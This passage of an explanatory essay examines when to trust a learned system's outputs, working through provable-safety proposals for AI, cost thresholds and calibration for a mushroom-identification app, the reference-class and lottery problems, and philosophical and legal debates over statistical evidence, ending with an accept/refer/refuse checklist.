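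For example, an AI system might propose a way to run a chemical plant. The world model would contain equations for temperature and pressure, and the specification might limit the yearly chance of unsafely high pressure to one in a million. Engineers would use the plan only if the verifier accepted a proof that it stays within this limit, so they wouldn't have to trust the system that produced the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues credit an earlier proposal by Eric Drexler, which also separates specifying a problem, solving it and checking the solution.

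The main objection concerns the world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs don't apply to the physical world, much as Fetzer had argued about programs, and that the dangers people worry about most are too complex to model well enough. The objection has more force here than it did for programs, because seL4's developers have to assume that a processor follows its manual, whereas a world model might have to predict how people respond to an AI system's advice.

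We can see how much this matters by adding up the risks. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε when the world model is adequate, and the probability that the model is inadequate is *w*, then

P[ harm ] ≤ ε + *w*.

Suppose the engineers have proved a limit of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their equations omit a dangerous reaction. The overall limit is then about 1%, and a stronger proof would hardly change it.

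A defender can reply, as Paulson did to Fetzer, that an imperfect model can still be accurate enough to rely on. A cautious model can allow for a range of possible reactions instead of assuming one. The system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a backup when they diverge. Dalrymple and colleagues' approach includes both such checks during use and proofs made in advance. Testing also has hidden assumptions, and writing a model down at least lets other people criticise it.

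This is a good reply for a chemical plant, where engineers know most of the relevant physics and can measure the pressure. It is less convincing for a general-purpose assistant, whose specification would have to define harm to people in terms a program can check. This is the mushroom app's problem on a much larger scale. Making the model more cautious doesn't help define harm, and it can make the system refuse useful actions because nobody can prove them safe.

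The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on these ideas through Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that Dalrymple initially directed. By 2026, progress has been clearest in proof and verification. AI systems can now write some machine-checked proofs of research-level mathematics, so writing proofs, which took about 20 person-years for seL4, may become less of an obstacle. Tools for proving things directly about networks have also improved, but the vision transformers in the 2026 competition had only two or three layers and labelled about 60% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Neither advance provides a world model or a specification for an assistant that talks to the public.

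## Deciding whether to act on an output when errors are costly

An error rate describes how often the mushroom app is wrong. Whether a user should eat a mushroom she has found also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and on whether a rate measured on other people's photographs applies to hers.

### From an error rate to a threshold

Suppose that eating a poisonous mushroom is 10,000 times as bad as throwing away an edible one, and take one discarded edible mushroom as the unit of cost. If *p* is the probability that the mushroom is poisonous, eating it has an expected cost of 10,000*p*, and discarding it has an expected cost of 1 − *p*. Eating it is the better choice only if

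10,000*p* < 1 − *p*, which means *p* < 1/10,001.

This *p* is the share of poisonous mushrooms among those that the app labels "edible", not the app's error rate. Suppose the app gave that label to 6,000 of its 10,000 test photographs, and 15 of those mushrooms were poisonous. The share is then one in 400, about 25 times the threshold. Someone who ate 400 such mushrooms would, on average, eat 399 edible ones and one poisonous one.

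In its other 35 errors, the app called an edible mushroom poisonous. The table compares the app with a stricter version and with a rule that calls every mushroom poisonous.

| | Poisonous, called edible | Edible, called poisonous | Error rate | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The app | 15 | 35 | 0.5% | 150,035 |
| A stricter version | 3 | 1,035 | 10.4% | 31,035 |
| Everything is "poisonous" | 0 | 6,020 | 60.2% | 6,020 |

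In this test, the rule with the fewest errors has the highest cost. A single poisonous mushroom labelled "edible" would be enough to make an app worse than no app at all. Harman, Kulkarni and colleagues (2009) point out in *Special Issue III* of the philosophy journal *Abstracta* that learning theory can aim to minimise expected cost instead of expected error, so developers can train for cost directly.

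A user may also be able to ask an expert. If the expert is always right, and asking is half as bad as wasting a mushroom, the user should eat the mushroom without asking if *p* is below 1/20,000, discard it without asking if *p* is above 1/2, and ask otherwise.

More evidence can also bring *p* below the threshold. When the app calls a mushroom edible, the odds that it is poisonous are 1 to 399. Suppose a spore print looks right for every edible mushroom, but for only one in 50 of the poisonous ones that the app calls edible. A print that looks right then lowers the odds to 1 to 19,950, which is low enough. But the one-in-50 rate must come from measurements of poisonous mushrooms that the app calls edible, because a species that looks edible in a photograph may have the right spores too.

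### Calibration

The threshold applies to a probability, so an app that reports probabilities would be more useful than one that reports only labels, as long as the probabilities are right. An app is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the observed frequencies over all photographs. Multicalibration also requires this within chosen groups. A calibrated app can still be useless. If 40% of all photographs show poisonous mushrooms, an app that reports 40% every time is calibrated, but it can't help anyone choose between two mushrooms.

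The raw scores of a neural network are often badly calibrated. To correct them, developers can sort labelled photographs by score, divide them into bins, and replace each score with the share of poisonous mushrooms in its bin. With 10,000 photographs in ten equal bins, each bin contains 1,000. If the lowest bin contains no poisonous mushrooms, the zero-failure rule gives a 95% upper limit of 0.3% on the probability that a mushroom in that bin is poisonous, which is 30 times the threshold.

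To confirm a probability below 1/10,001, the developers would need about 30,000 photographs to which the app gave such a low probability, and all of those mushrooms would have to be edible. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If experts mistake one edible mushroom in 1,000 for a poisonous one, about 30 of the 30,000 will be labelled poisonous, and even a perfect app will fail the test. If they mistake poisonous mushrooms for edible ones, a dangerous app may pass.

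Calibration also depends on the population. *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law* (Chiao, 2023) considers a test that detects 90% of the people who have some property and wrongly flags 20% of those who don't. If 10% of the population has the property, only a third of the people flagged have it. If 30% has it, the same test is right about roughly two-thirds of the people it flags. A reported 33% chance that a flagged person has the property would therefore be correct only in the first population.

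### Expected cost or the worst case

An alternative to minimising expected cost is to choose the action whose worst outcome costs least. The worst outcome of eating a mushroom costs 10,000 and the worst outcome of discarding it costs 1, so someone following this rule would never eat one. Because the rule doesn't use *p*, it would forbid eating even mushrooms from a supermarket.

The best argument for minimizing expected cost is that any other policy contradicts the user's own valuation. Suppose she rates one poisoning as being as bad as wasting 10,000 edible mushrooms, and a well-calibrated app gives each of 20,000 mushrooms a 1 in 20,000 chance of being poisonous. Eating them all would lead to one poisoning on average, while discarding them all would waste about 19,999 edible mushrooms. If she still prefers to discard them, she must think a poisoning is worse than she said, and should raise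 her rating and recalculate.

Nobody knows *p*, and this is a better argument for limiting the worst case than the fact that a dead user can't make up her loss over later meals. A cost of 10,000 is supposed to include that fact already. In the *Abstracta* symposium, the statistician Glenn Shafer recalls the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty. An insurance company faces risk because it can count on the law of large numbers, while a businessman faces uncertainty because he doesn't get many repeated chances under constant conditions. The forager is closer to the businessman when her mushroom belongs to a species the developers never sampled.

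We can combine the two approaches by taking the highest value of *p* that the evidence allows and minimising expected cost at that value. If none of the 1,000 photographs in a bin shows a poisonous mushroom, *p* could still be as high as 0.3% and the expected cost of eating as high as 30, so the user should discard the mushroom. Unlike the pure worst-case rule, this policy would let her eat one if the developers collected enough evidence. It seems the most sensible policy for errors this costly, although choosing a 95% limit rather than, say, a 99.9% one is a judgement about how cautious to be.

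### Whether accepting a rule is a value judgement

In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists have to make judgements of this kind whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so scientists have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. He said we would want much stronger evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

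Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and leave the decisions to others, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. One of his reasons was that the same hypothesis can matter to several decisions, and a mistake may be more serious in one than in another. A doctor deciding whether to give a child a polio vaccine needs more assurance that it is safe than a vet who wants to give it to a monkey, so no single verdict on the vaccine's safety can suit both.

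Jeffrey's point applies to the mushroom app. Someone captioning holiday photographs can use the label "edible" whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong, but a forager needs the probability that it is wrong to be below 1/10,001. A single built-in threshold would be wrong for at least one of them.

Rudner had anticipated this kind of reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has to accept the hypothesis that it is correct, so the same problem arises again. Jeffrey denied that having a degree of confidence in something means accepting a further hypothesis about it. He may be right about a person's own confidence, but the app's developers have to estimate a probability from data and decide when the estimate is good enough to release. That looks much more like what Rudner described.

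In 2000 Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument to earlier stages of research. She discussed studies of whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, in which different groups of pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same slides of liver tissue. When a slide is borderline, a pathologist can err towards missing tumours or towards counting too many. An expert who labels mushrooms has the same choice. If she marks every doubtful specimen "poisonous", her caution affects the probabilities that the app later reports. The developers can't remove such judgements by reporting numbers instead of labels, but they can write down the instructions they gave the experts, so users know which kind of error is more likely in the labels.

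### One photograph, several error rates

Suppose a user photographs a white mushroom in her county and the app labels it "edible". The photograph belongs to several groups in the developers' test.

| Group | Photographs | Poisonous |
|---|---|---|
| All those labelled "edible" | 6,000 | 15 (0.25%) |
| Those from her county | 2,000 | 2 (0.1%) |
| Those of white mushrooms | 40 | 3 (7.5%) |
| White mushrooms from her county | 2 | 0 |

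All four rates correctly describe the test, but each suggests a different probability for her mushroom. Choosing between them is the *reference-class problem*. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest group for which there are reliable statistics. That rules out the last row, which has only two photographs, but it gives no way to choose between the county and the colour, since neither of those groups contains the other. Narrowing the group further leads to the single photograph, for which data alone can't give a useful guarantee.

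Shafer raises the problem for jurors, who may hear opposing lawyers compare the same case with quite different sets of earlier cases. He thinks machine-learning methods are no help in choosing between those sets. That is a little too harsh for mushrooms, because the developers can check whether the rate differs with colour. Here it does. Even a cautious reading of three in 40 puts the true rate for white mushrooms at 2% or more, assuming the developers chose the group before they saw the results. There is also a botanical reason to take colour seriously, since some deadly species are white. But data can't settle which of the countless possible groups are worth checking.

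When errors are very harmful, a user can avoid some of the difficulty by using the highest rate from any relevant group with enough data. For the white mushroom, that rate is 7.5%, so she should not eat it. All four groups lead to the same decision, because none has enough data to show that *p* is below 1/10,001.

### The lottery paradox

We know that about 50 of the app's 10,000 verdicts are wrong, so each verdict is 99.5% likely to be right if we know nothing else about it. It seems reasonable to believe something that likely, so we might believe each verdict in turn. It then also seems reasonable to believe that all 10,000 are right, even though we know that some are wrong.

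This is a version of the *lottery paradox*, which Henry Kyburg described in 1961. In his version, each ticket in a large lottery will almost certainly lose, but one ticket has to win. If the app's errors are independent, 139 verdicts are more likely than not to include an error, and the chance that all 10,000 are right is about 1 in 6 × 10^21.

To avoid the contradiction, we have to give up one of the steps. Kyburg held that we can believe each verdict without believing that they are all correct. Someone who agrees with Jeffrey can have 99.5% confidence in each verdict without believing any of them outright. Others deny that a high probability is enough for belief.

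The paradox is less of a problem for action than for belief. A company that uses the app to sort an archive of photographs can act on every classification and still plan for about 50 complaints. It would go wrong only if it relied on all the classifications being right, for example by promising that a folder of 1,000 "edible" mushrooms contains no poisonous ones.

### Justified by a reliable method

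Harman and Kulkarni think that learning theory partly answers the question of what justifies induction. An earlier answer was that people justify their methods by adjusting their methods and beliefs until the two agree. Harman and Kulkarni object that this process gives fragile and unreliable results. They propose to justify a method by its *reliability*, the statistical likelihood that its conclusions are correct. Philosophers use the name *reliabilism* for the general view that beliefs are justified by the reliability of the methods that produce them. Learning theory shows that if a hypothesis class has a finite VC dimension, then with enough data, the rule that best fits the sample will very probably be close to the best in the class.

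On this view, the user of a well-tested app is justified, in an ordinary sense, in believing the verdict "edible", because the method that produced it is usually right. But nobody can promise her that this verdict isn't one of the 50 mistakes.

Michael Strevens, another contributor to the symposium, thinks this approach justifies methods without justifying any particular belief. In his example, a defender of the approach can tell a traveller about to board a plane only that our theory of aerodynamics came from a method that will eventually find the truth. Harman and Kulkarni reply that Strevens has confused their theory with one about learning in the very long run. Theirs concerns the next few cases, and they hold that the training data and the features of a new case do support a particular classification of it. This answers the traveller example, since a PAC guarantee holds for a finite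 sample. It does not solve the reference-class problem, because a method can be reliable for mushrooms in general and unreliable for white ones.

Shafer objects that the theory assumes a fixed population, which real applications seldom have. He quotes Leibniz, who made the same point to Jacob Bernoulli in 1703 about predicting deaths from past records: "New diseases attack mankind." Harman and Kulkarni reply that the assumption is close enough to true for some tasks, such as reading handwritten postcodes, and when conditions change slowly.

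Paul Thagard adds that we want more from a method than reliability. For example, he could spend an afternoon gathering evidence that everything in his study weighs less than 100 kilograms, and the conclusion would be very reliable but pointless. Harman and Kulkarni accept that their theory covers only part of inductive reasoning.

The guarantee requires the hypothesis class to have a finite VC dimension. In *A statistical learning approach to a problem of induction*, Zhao (2018) proves that no procedure can determine, for every hypothesis class definable by a formula of arithmetic, whether its VC dimension is finite. Zhao grants that we can usually tell once we have chosen a particular class. The developers of the mushroom app don't face this problem, because a network stored on a computer belongs to a finite class, which always has a finite VC dimension.

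### What courts want besides a high probability

Many legal scholars think that a reliable method is not enough for a verdict against an individual. Thomson (1986) discusses an accident caused by a cab, where the available evidence gives a probability of 0.6 that the cab belonged to Red Cab. In a civil case the plaintiff normally has to show only that her claim is more likely than not, so 0.6 should be enough. Yet it seems unjust to make Red Cab pay merely because it runs most of the cabs. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Thomson's reason is that if the court relied on the statistic and got the right company, that would be just luck. She thought that better evidence would have a causal connection to what happened. Ross notes that psychologists have found the same reluctance to rely on bare statistics in experiments and call it the Wells effect.

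This is puzzling because other evidence is fallible too. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two cases against the Blue Bus Company. In the first, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says that a Blue Bus vehicle caused the harm. In the second, there is no witness, but Blue Bus owns 70% of the buses in the area. The probability that a Blue Bus vehicle caused the harm is the same in both cases, but courts will generally act only on the witness's testimony.

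Enoch and colleagues explain the difference with a condition called *sensitivity*. A belief is sensitive if the person would most probably not have held it had it been false. If a different company's bus had caused the harm, the witness would probably have said so, but Blue Bus would still own 70% of the buses. They find the same pattern in lotteries. Someone who hasn't seen the result doesn't know that her ticket lost, even if its chance of winning was one in a million. Someone else, whose ticket had a one in a thousand chance, reads in the newspaper that it lost. Newspapers occasionally misprint results, so suppose there is still a one in a million chance that her ticket won. She does know that it lost, because the newspaper would probably have reported a win.

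By this standard the mushroom app is more like the witness than the market share, because its answer depends on the photograph. In a wood where 99.5% of the mushrooms are edible, a rule that always answers "edible" has the same error rate as the app, but it would give the same answer for a poisonous mushroom. An app can also be sensitive for some groups of mushrooms and not for others. App B labelled all ten death caps in its test edible, so its "edible" label is no evidence that a mushroom isn't a death cap.

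In 2010 the philosopher Martin Smith proposed a different test, which Enoch and colleagues also discuss. Evidence gives a claim *normic support* if the claim turning out false despite that evidence would need an explanation. If the witness is wrong, we expect to find a reason, such as bad light. If a bus from the smaller company caused the harm, there is nothing to explain, since we knew that 30% of buses were not blue. Smith holds that normic support can justify a belief even if another belief without it is more probable. McGlynn, in *Justification as 'would-be' knowledge*, rejects this account and defends the traditional view that a sufficiently high likelihood justifies a belief, even in lottery cases.

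Smith's test is hard to apply to a learned rule. When the app mislabels a photograph, there is always an explanation, because the rule is fixed and something in the picture led to that label. But nothing has gone wrong, as it has when bad light misleads a witness. The app did what it always does with such pictures, and its developers expected about 50 mistakes. Enoch and colleagues say they know of no illuminating account of which mistakes call for an explanation, and the app illustrates why we would need one.

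Sensitivity may matter less to a decision than to knowledge. Enoch and colleagues ask which of two criminal justice systems we would choose for our children. One convicts only on evidence of the philosophically better kind, and the other convicts fewer innocent people. Enoch and colleagues would choose the second, and regard preferring the first as a kind of fetishism about knowledge. A later paper, *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, returns to this charge.

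They still think courts have a practical reason to be wary of statistics. Suppose 1,000 people attend a match and only ten bought tickets. If a court would convict any of them on that figure alone, buying a ticket doesn't protect anyone from conviction, so people have less reason to buy one. This argument doesn't apply to foraging, because the way a forager decides what to eat doesn't change which mushrooms are poisonous. For the forager, a bare statistic is as good as any other evidence that gives the same probability, as long as it describes the right group.

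### When the output is about a person

Officials also use learned rules to help decide whom to release on bail or investigate for a crime. Chiao says people are uneasy about this because they think showing that something is "true of many people just like you" differs from showing that it is true of you. He doesn't find this reason decisive. A judge who refuses bail because the defendant has no steady job and a drug problem is also generalising from other people, and usually nobody has tested the judge's generalisations.

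Chiao also disputes the emphasis on sensitivity, because sensitivity depends on what would have happened in a single case. He would instead judge a method by how well it separates true cases from false ones across many cases. This explains what is wrong in another standard example, where 99 of the 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard and nobody can tell which one did not take part. A rule that convicts everyone in the yard would be right 99% of the time, but it would never clear anyone. How well the rule does also depends on whom we count, because it does clear some innocent people if we include prisoners who were elsewhere in the building.

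Chiao accepts that the argument about incentives has some force, but says its importance varies because many people obey the law for other reasons. He adds that refusing to use statistics can also be unjust. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a man sentenced to death in Georgia presented a study showing that people who killed white victims were far more likely to be sentenced to death than those who killed black victims. The US Supreme Court rejected his claim by five votes to four because the study did not show that any official had discriminated against him in particular.

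Renée Jorgensen gives the objection a different basis. She argues that a right to be treated as an individual permits statistical prediction only if people can anticipate which facts about them will count and can act to avoid them. This excludes properties they did not choose. A bail algorithm that uses missed court dates could meet this condition, but one that uses age could not. *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* takes a position between Smith's and Chiao's. It finds problems with software that relies on bare statistics, but argues that a computed DNA match may sometimes count as evidence about the individual.

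These arguments seem strongest when a decision involves blaming someone. A court that convicts a person declares that she did something, and she can fairly complain if the evidence would have been the same whatever she had done. A forecast is not a claim about what she did, so it is better to ask whether it is accurate for people like her and whether the people harmed by its mistakes also benefit from it.

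### Accept, refer or refuse

Accepting an output means acting on it, referring it means passing the case to someone with better evidence, and refusing it means doing whatever would be safest without it.

1. Write down what each mistake would cost and who would bear it, then calculate the threshold. If people disagree about the costs, try several values. Even if a poisoning were only 1,000 times as bad as a wasted mushroom, the app's one in 400 would be too high.
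2. See whether anyone can check the output directly. If a cheap and dependable check exists, as it does for the factors of a number, use it and accept whatever passes.
3. Compare the input with those in the test. If it is of a kind that the test didn't include, refer it.
4. Look up how often this particular answer was wrong, in the narrowest relevant group with enough labelled examples. If several groups qualify and a mistake would be severe, use the highest rate.
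5. Calculate the upper limit for that rate and accept the output if the limit is below the threshold. A forager can accept "poisonous", because a mistake costs her one mushroom.
6. If the limit is too high, refer the case when an expert's opinion costs less than the safest action, and otherwise refuse the output. The forager should show an "edible" mushroom to an expert, or throw it away if she can't find one.
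7. If the output is about a person, find out whether it would have been different had she acted differently, and give her a chance to contest it. If it only reports how often people like her are guilty, refuse to treat it as proof that she is.
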